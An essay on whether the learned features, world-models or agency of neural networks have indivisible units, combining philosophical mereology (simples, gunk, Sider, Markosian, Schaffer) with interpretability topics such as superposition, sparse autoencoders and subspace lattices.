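# Simples and Gunk in Learned Representations: Whether an AI System's World-Model or Agency Has Indivisible Units

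## What are simples and gunk, and what is there to divide in a neural network?

Mereology is the branch of philosophy that studies parts and wholes. One of its oldest questions is whether dividing a thing must eventually yield pieces that have no parts of their own. Philosophers call such a piece a simple, and they call a thing whose every part divides further gunk. The question usually concerns matter or space, but it also applies to what a neural network has learned. For example, a language model, which is a network trained to predict text, might contain a unit that becomes active when the text is about Albert Einstein. That unit might be a single thing, or it might combine "scientist", "German" and "famous". "Scientist" might then divide into pieces, and those pieces might divide too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) split an "Einstein" unit into pieces of roughly this sort in *Sparse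 Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Whether such division ends matters to interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, because explaining a network piece by piece requires knowing what the pieces are.

### Parts, simples and gunk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) gives the standard definitions. Parthood obeys three rules: everything is part of itself, a part of a part of a thing is part of that thing, and no two different things are parts of each other. The first rule is a convenience, like counting a number as less than or equal to itself. In ordinary speech, "part" usually means a *proper part*, which is any part of a thing other than the whole thing. Two things overlap if they have a part in common. A thing z is the *sum* of x and y if x and y are both parts of z and every part of z overlaps x or y, so that z contains x and y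 and nothing else.

A *simple* is a thing with no proper parts. *Gunk*, the philosopher David Lewis's term, is a thing whose every part has further proper parts, so it contains no simples. Since a part of a part is a part, any part of gunk is also gunk. The definition doesn't require a simple to be small. A simple that takes up more than a point, such as a region with no smaller parts, is an *extended simple*, and philosophers disagree about whether there could be one.

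Most mereologists also accept supplementation, the principle that if a thing has a proper part, it has another part that does not overlap the first. If "scientist" is a proper part of "Einstein", for example, something should be left over when "scientist" is taken away. Without supplementation, a thing could count as gunk just by containing an endless series of parts, each inside the last, with no remainder at any stage, which is hardly what anyone means by gunk.

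Everything may consist of simples, everything may be gunk, or the world may contain some of each. Classical mereology, the standard formal theory of parthood, is consistent with all three possibilities, although philosophers still argue over whether gunk is possible in any stronger sense. The theory does imply that gunk must have infinitely many parts. A chain of ever smaller parts cannot loop back on itself, so dividing a thing with finitely many parts has to stop somewhere.

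The line between 0 and 1 provides a model of gunk if the only regions are intervals without their endpoints and sums of such intervals, so that points are not regions. One region is part of another if it lies inside it. The interval from 0 to 1 has the interval from 0 to 1/2 as a proper part, which has the interval from 0 to 1/4 as a proper part, and so on. After n halvings the length is 1/2ⁿ, which is never zero, so every interval can be halved again. The intervals from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1 both leave out the midpoint, but their sum is still the whole interval, because any region inside the whole must overlap one half or the other. The logician Alfred Tarski used a general version of this construction, which works in any number of dimensions and shows that a theory without simples is consistent.

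If the regions are instead intervals that include their endpoints, and an interval may begin and end at the same place, then the interval from 1/3 to 1/3 is a region. It is a single point with no proper parts, and every longer interval contains such points. Longer intervals can still be halved forever, but the line is no longer gunk because it has simples among its parts. Endless division is therefore not enough for gunk, and whether the line has simples depends on what counts as a region.

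The same dependence will arise for networks, so a relative notion is useful. A thing is a *simple of a kind* if it belongs to some kind, such as features or agents, and has no proper part of that kind. A brick is a simple among bricks, even though it has parts that are not bricks.

### Neurons, weights, activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the neurons' outputs change with every input. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its *activation*, which one can treat as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension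 for each number in the list.

A network has finitely many weights and neurons, so if these and their sums are its only parts, it consists of simples. But these simples explain almost nothing. A single weight among billions does not stand for anything a person could name. Neurons are somewhat easier to interpret, but a single neuron is often active for several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. In some places the individual neuron is not even a natural unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that where no function such as ReLU acts on each number separately, one could rotate the whole space of activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, which would change the axes without changing what the network computes.

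The more interesting question concerns what the network has learned, starting with its *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being about Einstein. Researchers disagree about which object inside the network corresponds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) applies the word to the internal object itself, defined as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature but were dissatisfied, observing that "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, whereas "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture. This is an intuition about simples, but it comes without a test for telling a mixture from an ingredient.

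The usual candidate for the internal object is a *direction*. If feature 1 has the direction w₁ and is present with strength x₁, and likewise for the others, the activation h is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

The dot product w₁·h measures how far h extends along w₁, and so how strongly feature 1 is present. A direction usually involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this distributed representation with local coding, in which a single neuron stands for a concept. It also describes the property that makes directions attractive, which is that they add. The vector for an elephant and a pink ball together is approximately the vector for the elephant plus the vector for the ball. On this picture, if "Einstein" is nothing more than "scientist", "German" and "famous", its vector should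 be the sum of theirs.

### Three features in two dimensions

Directions at right angles do not disturb one another, but a space of n dimensions has room for only n of them. *Superposition* is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. One can work through the smallest interesting case by hand. Take three features and a plane, and give the features arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

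w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5, where perpendicular arrows would give 0. So the reading for feature 1 picks up some interference from the others:

w₁·h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

If feature 1 is present with strength 1 and the others are absent, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which match the true strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU both features have half their true strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no features are present.

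The scheme therefore works to the extent that the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely present. If each of the three occurs independently in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of inputs. If each occurs independently in half of inputs, two or more occur together half the time, so the scheme works poorly.

Elhage and colleagues describe the choice as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the cost of interference. For a network without ReLU, and features of equal importance, the quantity to minimise is roughly

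Σᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum penalises features that the network fails to represent, and the second penalises overlap. Keeping two perpendicular arrows and dropping the third feature gives a loss of 1. The triangle adds nothing to the first sum but 1.5 to the second, since each of the six ordered pairs contributes 0.25. Shortening the arrows reduces the total to 1 at best, so representing the third feature never improves on dropping it. With ReLU, and with one feature present at a time, negative overlap adds nothing to the loss. The triangle then has a loss of 0, while dropping a feature still gives a loss of 1.

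Features in superposition therefore do not each occupy a separate portion of the space. On a measure that Elhage and colleagues define, each feature in the triangle has two-thirds of a dimension, but the plane cannot be divided into three separate parts with one for each feature. Larger spaces can hold many more features per dimension, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. How far large language models work this way is less certain, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in them as a hypothesis.

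### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the researcher does not know the list. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train to find one. It rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In slightly simplified notation, the form that Leask and colleagues give has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

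f = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

Here h is the activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, with m rows and n columns, and adds a list b of m constants. Then σ, which may be ReLU, removes negative values and leaves most of the numbers at zero. The result f is a list of m numbers, one for each *latent*. A latent is a dictionary entry made up of a direction and a rule for when it is active. The encoder supplies the rule, and latent i is active when the i-th number in f is above zero. The directions are the columns of the decoder matrix D, which has n rows and m columns. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's number in f, adds up the results, and adds a list c of n constants to give ĥ, the reconstruction.

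Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the loss small over many activations. The first term in the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, S(f) is a penalty for using latents, commonly the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions add a third term, for instance to revive latents that no longer activate. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually hold the columns of D at length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without making f any sparser.

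The researcher sets two quantities that bear directly on the question of simples, and neither comes from the network under study. The *dictionary size* m is the number of latents available, usually several times n. The sparsity coefficient λ controls how many latents are active at once, and a higher value gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

In the triangle, a dictionary of three latents can hold w₁, w₂ and w₃, one for each feature. Suppose we add a fourth latent, and features 1 and 2 occur together fairly often. The sum of their arrows, w₁ + w₂, also has length 1 and points halfway between them. If the fourth latent has that direction, an input with both features needs one active latent at strength 1 instead of two, which halves the sparsity penalty for that input. Nothing in the geometry marks the new arrow as a compound. The arrow for "1 and 2" added to the arrow for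 "1 and 3" gives exactly w₁, so someone who began with the compounds could derive the supposed ingredient from them.

Vector addition alone therefore does not establish what is part of what. It is also a different operation from the mereological sum, because adding a vector to itself doubles its length, while the mereological sum of a thing with itself is just that thing.

### World-models and agents

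Features are the smallest candidates for division here. A *world-model* is larger, and is a network's internal representation of the situation its inputs come from. For example, Leask and colleagues mention that networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello represent the state of the board. One can ask whether such a model has basic objects, such as squares or discs, that it uses to represent everything else. The model's structure need not match the structure of what it represents. A finite formula can describe a line that has no smallest regions, and a network with finitely many weights might likewise represent something gunky.

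If a network acts as an *agent*, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, we can also ask whether it divides into smaller agents. These would be systems inside it, each with its own goals, whose interaction produces the behaviour of the whole, much as a committee's decisions come from its members. Philosophers disagree about whether a group's members are parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known difficulty about teams. A player's fingers are part of the player, and the player is part of the team, but it sounds wrong to call the fingers part of the team. One reply is that the fingers are part of the team, but only indirectly. The relative notion of a simple avoids some of this difficulty for agents, since neither fingers nor weights are agents. An agent may have billions of weights among its parts and still be a simple among agents, provided that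 none of its proper parts is an agent.

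## Must division come to an end?

Classical mereology doesn't settle whether division must end, so anyone who thinks it must end needs a further argument. David Lewis introduced the phrase "atomless gunk" in *Parts of Classes* (1991) for things that divide without end. *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk* (Sider 1993) used the idea against van Inwagen's theory of which objects exist, and the recent debate owes much to that argument.

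### Could there be gunk?

The theory was Peter van Inwagen's. In *Material Beings* (1990) he held that several things make up a further object only if their activity constitutes a life. It follows that every material object is either a simple or a living thing, so strictly speaking there are no tables. Van Inwagen softened this result by paraphrase: someone who mentions a table says something false, but there is a truth nearby about simples in a table-like arrangement. Sider pointed out that the paraphrase only works if there are simples. His argument runs roughly as follows, where a world is a way things could have been:

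1. If van Inwagen's theory is necessarily true, then a world without simples or living things cannot contain any material objects.
2. There could be a world without simples or living things that did contain material objects, such as a large sphere of gunk.
3. So van Inwagen's theory is not necessarily true.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 2. Sider notes that Anaxagoras and Leibniz thought the actual world was like this. He adds that physicists found parts in hydrogen atoms and then in protons, and that at one point it was at least a legitimate hypothesis that they would keep finding parts forever. He thinks a metaphysical theory should not make a legitimate scientific hypothesis impossible.

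Van Inwagen could restrict his theory to worlds with simples, including ours. But then some other account of composition must be acceptable in gunky worlds. His arguments against the rival accounts don't depend on whether a world contains gunk, so if they fail in gunky worlds, they also fail in ours.

Someone who denies that gunk is possible has better options. One is to say that legitimate hypotheses sometimes turn out to be impossible. Scientists once had other ideas about the structure of water, yet many philosophers follow Saul Kripke in holding that water could not have been anything but H₂O. Sider replies that the old conjecture concerned the clear liquid we drink, and a clear liquid with a different structure is still possible, whether or not it would count as water. He sees no similar way to reinterpret the hypothesis of gunk. Another option is to accept that everything must consist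 of simples and treat this as an acceptable drawback. Sider answers that he would sooner reject any theory that rules gunk out, but this will not persuade someone who doesn't share his intuition that gunk is possible. Tarski's model doesn't help much either, since a defender of simples can say that not everything consistent is possible.

Sider later proposed a reductive account of possibility and necessity that he took to undermine his 1993 argument. Strohminger (2013), in *Modal Humeanism and Arguments from Possibility*, argues that the account does not undermine it.

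### What would a simple be like?

The definition of a simple leaves open what else is true of simples. In *Simples*, Markosian (1998) called this the Simple Question: under what conditions, preferably stated without the notion of a part, is an object a simple?

Markosian doubts the natural view that only points are simples, though he agrees that a point-sized object would be one. If only points were simples, a perfectly solid sphere alone in its world would need infinitely many parts, whether points or gunk. A world with exactly one extended object would then be impossible, which Markosian finds unacceptable.

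If a simple is instead something that the laws of physics prevent anyone from dividing, then a chain with unbreakable links is a simple, although its links are plainly parts of it. So is a bomb that would be annihilated by any attempt to dismantle it. Requiring that a simple be impossible to divide in any circumstances is too strict, because even a point might grow and then split. If one rules out such changes, only points qualify, and the lonely sphere is a problem again.

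Markosian's own answer is that a simple is a maximally continuous object. It fills an unbroken region of space, and no larger unbroken region containing that one is also full of matter. The solid sphere is therefore an extended simple, even if someone could saw it in half. The obvious objection is that it already has two halves. Markosian replies that talk of halves is about regions of space and the matter in them, which he calls conceptual parts, and that a half need not be an object in its own right. He accepts the odd results that a perfectly solid statue has no arm, strictly speaking, and that when two simples touch, both cease to exist and a new one takes their place.

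Extended simples don't depend on this criterion. Simons, in *Extended Simples* (2004), objects to the assumption that a thing must have parts corresponding to the parts of the region it occupies. Kris McDaniel, in a 2007 paper also called *Extended Simples*, gives a reason to reject it. If an object and its region are distinct, and distinct things can occur in any combination, then an object without parts need not occupy a region without parts. One can deny that objects and regions combine so freely, but the fact that a region has halves does not by itself show that its occupant does. McDaniel nevertheless opposed the maximally continuous view, and Markosian later defended it against him. Kovacs, in *What do we want to know when we ask the Simple Question?*, suggests that philosophers would make more progress by replacing the Simple Question with several more specific ones.

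### Contact and size

Dean Zimmerman argued in 1996 that extended objects cannot consist of simples. His argument concerns contact, and *The Structure of Gunk* (Russell 2009) gives a short version of the puzzle. Suppose one block fills the line from 0 to 1, another fills it from 1 to 2, and they touch. If space contains points, what occupies the point at 1? If nothing does, there is a gap. If both blocks do, they overlap. If only one does, the blocks differ in a way that seems arbitrary. Gunky space has no such point, so the puzzle doesn't arise.

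Sider (2000) defends the asymmetry in *Simply Possible*. He argues that pointlike objects are surely possible, and that if they can occur in any combination and always compose something, one block could have an end point while its neighbour lacks one. In his view, the consequences only seem implausible. Contact is therefore a reason to favour gunk, but it hardly proves that no other account works.

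Gunk has its own difficulty with size. Take an interval of length 1 in Tarski's gunky line and mark off a piece of length 1/4 in the middle. Two gaps remain. Mark off a piece of length 1/16 in the middle of each, then a piece of length 1/64 in the middle of each of the four remaining gaps, and so on. Each stage has twice as many pieces as the one before, each a quarter as long, so the total length is

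1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2

After n stages every gap is shorter than 1/2ⁿ, so any region inside the interval, however small, overlaps some marked piece. If every part of a whole overlaps one of its pieces, the whole is the sum of those pieces. Pieces with a total length of 1/2 therefore add up to an interval of length 1. A line with points avoids this contradiction because the pieces leave out a "dust" of scattered points whose total length is also 1/2, but Tarski's line contains no such dust.

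Russell proves a more general result. In a space shaped anything like ordinary space, three attractive claims cannot all be true: that no region is a mere boundary, that every region has arbitrarily small parts, and that a whole is never larger than the combined size of countably many parts that compose it. He describes several ways to resolve the conflict.

- Arntzenius (2004), in *Gunk, Topology and Measure*, favours an account based on size, which ignores differences of size zero. Points disappear, but the dust survives as a region that has a length and contains no interval. It still divides forever.
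- Peter Forrest removes the dust and keeps the sum of the marked pieces distinct from the whole interval. This violates supplementation, because the sum is a proper part of the interval and nothing is left over.
- One can keep Tarski's regions and let sizes add up only for finitely many parts. Someone could then build a mile-long bridge from half a mile's worth of concrete, given infinitely many steps and no law against it. Some sizes also become arbitrary. The sum of the pieces marked at the first, third, fifth and later odd stages could have any length from 1/3 to 5/6.

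None of these options is comfortable, but points also lead to paradoxes. Banach and Tarski proved that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many sets of points and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Forrest (2004), in *Grit or Gunk*, concludes from intuitions about size that an extended thing of finite size has either no points or only finitely many. So the difficulty about size rules out the simplest theory of gunk but not more complicated ones.

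### What divisions and failures to divide can show

Even if gunk is possible, the actual world may contain none. In *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, Schaffer (2003) asks what evidence there is that the world is ultimately made of simples. The history of science gives little reason to think so. Chemists' "atoms" turned out to contain electrons, protons and neutrons, and protons and neutrons turned out to contain quarks, which some physicists suspect have parts as well. Predictions that physics was nearly finished also have a poor record, including Max Born's prediction in 1928 that it would be over in six months.

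Schaffer thinks that an argument from physics to simples would have to show that physics will one day be complete, that the complete theory will describe particles, and that those particles will have no parts. He finds no good evidence for any of these claims. The problem with the third is the least obvious. A theory might explain everything that happens in terms of particles that have parts, provided the parts were "boring", meaning that the properties of the whole fixed all of theirs. Blaise Pascal imagined that each bit of matter contained a tiny universe, whose matter contained still tinier ones, and so on forever. If the same laws held at every level, physics could be complete and there would still be no simples. Schaffer concludes that we should withhold judgment on whether there is a bottom level.

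How strongly past divisions support endless division depends on how likely each stopping point seemed beforehand. Suppose someone starts out thinking it 50% likely that division goes on forever, and then sees five divisions succeed. This rules out only an end before the fifth division. If she thought that division, supposing it ended at all, had a 50% chance of stopping at each stage, the finite possibilities keep only 1/32 of their initial probability, and she should now be about 97% confident that division is endless. If she instead thought it equally likely to stop after any number of divisions from 0 to 999, almost all the finite possibilities survive, and her confidence should rise only to 50.1%. Even in this second case, she should be 99.95% confident that a sixth division will succeed. A run of successes can therefore be an excellent reason to expect another part while giving almost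 no reason to expect infinitely many. It also can't distinguish gunk from a line with points, because such a line divides forever too.

Failing to divide something is stronger evidence that it has no parts when the test was more likely to reveal any parts it had. If a test would reveal parts 90% of the time when they exist, a failure cuts the odds that there are parts to a tenth of what they were. If it would reveal them 10% of the time, the odds fall by only a tenth. The evidence is weaker still if the parts might be inseparable, like the links of an unbreakable chain. No one has isolated a quark, but physicists have good evidence from scattering experiments that protons contain them. And if the parts make no difference to how the whole behaves, even a complete physics might give no sign of them.

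Schaffer says what evidence would change his mind. Continual discovery of new kinds of structure would support endless descent. A complete physics would support a level that fixes everything else, whether or not it has uninteresting parts below it. There would be evidence for simples only if that physics described particles and these proved indivisible.

### Does everything need a foundation?

Some philosophers think there must be a bottom level whatever experiments show, on the grounds that wholes depend on their parts and dependence cannot go on forever. *Turtles all the way down* (Cameron 2008) examines this idea. An infinite chain of dependence need not be a problem. The set whose only member is Socrates depends on Socrates, the set whose only member is that set depends on it, and so on without end, but every set in the chain ultimately depends on Socrates. If gunky wholes depend on their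 parts, nothing plays the role that Socrates plays here, because every part depends on further parts.

Cameron shares the intuition that an endless chain of dependence is impossible, but he thinks the usual arguments for it are weak. One is that composition could never get started, but this treats dependence as if it took time. God could presumably create a whole and its infinitely many parts at once. Another is that the chain itself must depend on something outside it. Perhaps it does, but that thing might be at the top of another endless chain.

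Cameron's own argument is that in an endless chain, each thing is explained by the things below it, but no single collection of things explains everything that needs explaining, as a foundation would. Other things being equal, a unified explanation is better than many separate ones, so there is some reason to believe in a foundation. Cameron compares this principle to Ockham's razor and admits that it supports only a claim about the actual world. It gives no reason to think gunk impossible, so it does not undermine premise 2 of Sider's argument. Orilia (2009), in *Bradley's Regress and Ungrounded Dependence*, argues that it does not support even the claim about the actual world.

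The existence of a foundation also does not by itself imply that there are simples. Schaffer came to hold that the world as a whole is the one fundamental thing and that its parts depend on it. If he is right, everything could be gunk and still have a foundation. A foundation also need not be a finite number of steps away. In one of Cameron's examples, each positive number depends on all the smaller ones and ultimately on zero, but none depends on zero directly because there is always another number in between.

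In *Reality has no fundamental level*, Cameron has since turned against the idea that reality must have a foundation. Ó Conaill and Pearson (2023) reply to opponents of foundations that there is currently no reason to think a world without one is possible. If they are right, this counts against gunk only on the assumption that wholes depend on their parts.

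## What makes one representation part of another?

Whether a thing divides without end depends on what counts as a part of it. What counts as a part is fairly clear for blocks and stretches of space but much less clear for representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "Rationality is part of personhood" among the uses of "part" that mereology might cover, and adds that such uses are contentious. One difficulty, from Lewis, is that it is hard to see how one thing could be part of another twice, as the letter "e" would have to be part of "mereology".

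A useful part-whole relation between representations should at least obey the three rules for parthood. Three candidates do, if items that are parts of each other count as the same item. The first compares subspaces of activation space, the second compares the inputs on which features are active, and the third compares the contents of concepts. Which representations are simples depends on which relation is used.

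### Inclusion of subspaces

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace and treats whether a given subspace means anything as a further question. A subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. The subspaces of a plane are the plane itself, each line through the origin, and the origin alone. One subspace is part of another if the other contains it.

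The origin lies in every subspace, so if it counted as a part, all subspaces would overlap. Most mereologists reject an item that is part of everything, and if the origin is excluded, the simples are lines. Any proper part of a subspace has fewer dimensions than the whole, so division always reaches a line after finitely many steps. This seems to support the view that there are simples.

The trouble is that nothing settles which lines a plane consists of. Take the vector (3, 4), which extends 3 units along one standard axis and 4 along the other. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, they point along (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2), and the same vector extends

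(3 + 4)/√2 ≈ 4.95 and (−3 + 4)/√2 ≈ 0.71

units along them. If we turn the standard axes by about 53 degrees instead, the vector extends 5 units along one axis and has no second ingredient. The axes need not even be perpendicular. Any two different lines through the origin generate the whole plane, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

The underlying problem is that subspaces violate the distributive law. Let X and Y be the standard axes and D the diagonal line between them. Write ∩ for what two subspaces have in common, + for the smallest subspace containing both, and 0 for the origin. Then

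D ∩ (X + Y) = D

(D ∩ X) + (D ∩ Y) = 0

The first line holds because X + Y is the whole plane, and the second because D meets each axis only at the origin. Sets, by contrast, obey the distributive law. If D were a set whose members all belonged to X or Y, it would share members with at least one of them. So, as *Non-Unitary Quantum Logic* points out, one cannot model three lines in a plane as sets. In *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, Birkhoff and von Neumann (1936) identified the failure of the distributive law as the central difference between the logics of quantum and classical mechanics. In their example, X and Y correspond to finding a particle on one side of a boundary or the other, and D to finding it in a state symmetric about the boundary.

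The plane is therefore not the mereological sum of its axes, because every part of a mereological sum overlaps one of the things summed, and D overlaps neither X nor Y. The plane is only the smallest subspace that contains both axes. Taking X away from the plane also leaves no definite remainder, because any other line in the plane would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* notes that a typical subspace has infinitely many complements.

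Things are different in a Boolean algebra, the kind of structure that sets form under union, intersection and complement. Suppose a, b and c are simples and a lies within the sum of b and c. By the distributive law,

a = a ∩ (b + c) = (a ∩ b) + (a ∩ c)

If a simple a is part of the sum of two simples b and c, then a must overlap b or c. Two simples overlap only if they are identical, so a is b or c. The sum therefore contains no other simples, and the same holds for longer lists. In an atomic Boolean algebra, where everything has simples among its parts, each whole is therefore the sum of exactly one set of simples. Birkhoff and von Neumann also state a converse for finite-dimensional structures like the subspaces of a plane: if independent basic elements combine to give everything else, the structure is a Boolean algebra.

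Indivisible units can therefore exist without any set of them being privileged. One can recover a Boolean algebra by choosing a set of axes and admitting only the subspaces spanned by some of them, but inclusion gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. Sparsity, for example, could provide a reason if typical activations involve only a few of the axes at a time.

A linear structure need not have smallest subspaces. *Von Neumann and Lattice Theory* (Birkhoff, 1958) describes an example, von Neumann's continuous geometry. The size of a subspace is its share of the whole space's dimensions, so a line in a plane has size 1/2. Embedding the plane in a four-dimensional space in a way that doubles every dimension turns the line into a plane, which still has size 1/2 but now contains lines of size 1/4. Further doublings give subspaces of size 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Filling in the limits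 produces a structure with subspaces of every size from 0 to 1, and so no smallest one above zero. The activation space of a network layer does have smallest subspaces, because the layer's fixed number of neurons gives it finitely many dimensions, not because it is linear.

### Inclusion of inputs

Every input that activates a feature for dogs also activates a feature for animals, which is active on other inputs too. If one feature is part of another when all of its inputs also activate the other, then "dog" is a proper part of "animal".

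*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) proposes representing concepts by subspaces, with the subspace for a broader concept containing those for narrower ones. One vector generates the line for "man fishing on a boat", another the line for "man fishing not on a boat", and together they generate the plane for "man fishing". Subspaces still differ from sets here, because every man who is fishing is either on a boat or not, but the plane contains vectors that lie on neither line.

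Sets of inputs form a Boolean algebra, whose simples are the sets containing a single input. But a feature that is active on exactly one sentence would hardly be a useful concept, so it makes more sense to look for simples only among the sets of inputs on which some feature of the network is active. "Dog" is then simple if the network has no narrower feature, such as "poodle".

With this restriction, the guarantee of a unique set of simples disappears. Suppose a network has four features, which are active on these sets of inputs:

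{a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}

None of the two-input features contains another feature, and any two of them add up to the three-input feature. This is the same problem as with the plane and its lines, although the sets themselves obey the distributive law. Under this relation, two features that are active on exactly the same inputs also count as one, even if they are in different layers and have different effects.

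Some evidence suggests that language models represent a hierarchy like this. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and predicts whether one concept falls under another by comparing how far each extends along directions for various attributes. The method's F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases and have a maximum of 100, reached 77.1 for animals in a LLaMA model and 75.6 for foods in a Gemma model. In every domain, it beat random directions and a simpler method based on averages. The operation for finding what two concepts have in common did less well as a form of set intersection. For "horse" and "zebra" it returned "pony", "stallion" and "foal", even though a pony is not a zebra. The results therefore support an approximate hierarchy more than an exact algebra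 of sets.

### Inclusion of content

One can also think of "animal" as part of "dog", because calling something a dog means saying that it is an animal and adding something more. In this sense, "scientist", "German" and "famous" might be parts of "Einstein".

Inclusion of content runs in the opposite direction to inclusion of inputs. Suppose each concept is a set of conditions, and an input falls under the concept if it meets them all. Adding a condition can exclude inputs but can never let new ones in. So if C(x) is the set of conditions for x, I(x) is the set of inputs that meet them, and ⊆ means "is included in", then

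if C(animal) ⊆ C(dog), then I(dog) ⊆ I(animal)

*PHyCLIP* (2025), a paper on joint representations of images and text, uses the same reversal. It defines a concept by the set of concepts it contains, and places taxonomies such as "a dog is an animal" in the *dual* order, which has the same items with the relation reversed.

A feature can therefore be indivisible by one relation and divisible by the other. Suppose a network's only features are "animal", "dog" and "cat". If parts are defined by inputs, "animal" divides into "dog" and "cat", which are simples. If parts are defined by content, "animal" is a simple and a proper part of both "dog" and "cat". Dividing "animal" into "dog" and "cat" gives more specific features, while dividing "Einstein" into "scientist", "German" and "famous" gives more general ones. Either kind of division could end while the other continued.

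Treating parthood as inclusion of subspaces can give yet another answer. Suppose the vector for "Einstein" is the sum of the vectors for "scientist", "German" and "famous". "Einstein" would then have parts by content, but it would be a simple as a subspace, because its vector spans only a line, and a line contains no smaller subspace except the zero subspace.

Content also causes trouble for supplementation. If "animal" is a proper part of "dog", taking it away should leave something, perhaps "canine", but the imaginary network has no such feature. In other cases the remainder is hard even to describe. "Red" seems to include "coloured", but the only obvious thing to add to "coloured" to get "red" is red itself.

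Researchers can use a looser relation than parthood. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) counts a lower-level feature as the child of a higher-level one if it contributes at least 2.5% of that feature's total weight, compared with 0.2% if all 500 lower-level features contributed equally. This is a reasonable way to draw a hierarchy, but it does not guarantee that a child of a child is a child. A feature that contributes 2.5% to a child that itself contributes 2.5% adds only 0.0625% to the parent through that child. The paper also takes finer concepts from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, using facts such as that a tyre is part of a car. That relation is between the objects represented, and a representation of a car need not contain a representation of a tyre.

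### Why a network cannot literally be gunk

Someone could try to avoid choosing between these relations by pointing out that networks are finite. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits. If its parts are nonempty sets of those bits, it has at most 2^(112 billion) − 1 parts, which is a finite number.

The other ways of counting parts also give a finite number. A layer that produces n numbers of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16n) different activations. A computer can distinguish only finitely many of the infinitely many lines in a geometric plane. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens, and so finitely many sets of such texts. The number of contents is also finite if every difference in content makes some difference to the network's states or behaviour. Since gunk must have infinitely many parts, a network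 cannot literally be gunk by any of the three relations.

The argument applies to the network as stored information. The chip that stores it is a physical object, so the chip is gunk if matter is gunk.

Bits are no more useful as simples than single weights, and larger components may not be the right units either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, layers or attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text). Some representations may span several layers. Interpretability researchers want units that carry a concept or do a causal job, such as making a model refuse a request. A unit that carries a concept may not do a causal job, since a network could represent a concept without using it.

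The remaining question is about simples of a kind, and finiteness partly answers it too. Given a part relation and an exact definition of a feature, it follows by logic alone that any network with features has simple ones, because it has finitely many features and dividing them into smaller features must stop somewhere. Experiments are needed to find out where division stops, which could be at a few thousand recognisable concepts or at something not much larger than a bit, and whether the network or the researcher's method determines that point. If carrying a concept is a matter of degree, there may be no sharp stopping point.

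### Does the number of units level off?

One possible test is to give a method room for more and more units, doubling from 1,000 up to 64,000, and see how many it uses. If it never uses more than about 1,700, it has reached *saturation*. If it keeps using most of the room available, there is no evidence of a fixed stock of units. The limit set by the number of bits is far too high to show up in a test like this.

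A method that benefits from ready-made combinations can keep adding latents long after it has found every ingredient, so continued growth does not show that there are no simples. In the triangle of three features, for example, a fourth latent for a combination was worth adding. In general, k ingredients have 2^k − 1 possible combinations, counting each ingredient alone as one, which gives 7 for three ingredients and more than a million for 20.

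Saturation can also be misleading, because training may fail to use the extra units or the data may be too limited to reveal more. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, even a method with good theoretical guarantees will not separate them, so what looks like one indivisible unit may be two.

Saturation is better evidence for a fixed stock of units if the number of units found stays the same when researchers add more varied data and repeat the training. It is better still if the method finds the right number in artificial networks whose units the researchers chose. But a method could find the same number of units each time without finding the same units. For example, a method that describes vectors in a plane by perpendicular axes will never need more than two axes, but it could return a different pair each time.

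### Existence, uniqueness and completeness

Leask and colleagues call the units that a method finds canonical only if they meet three separate conditions: they are the smallest of their kind, they are the only such set, and they are complete, meaning that together they account for everything the network represents.

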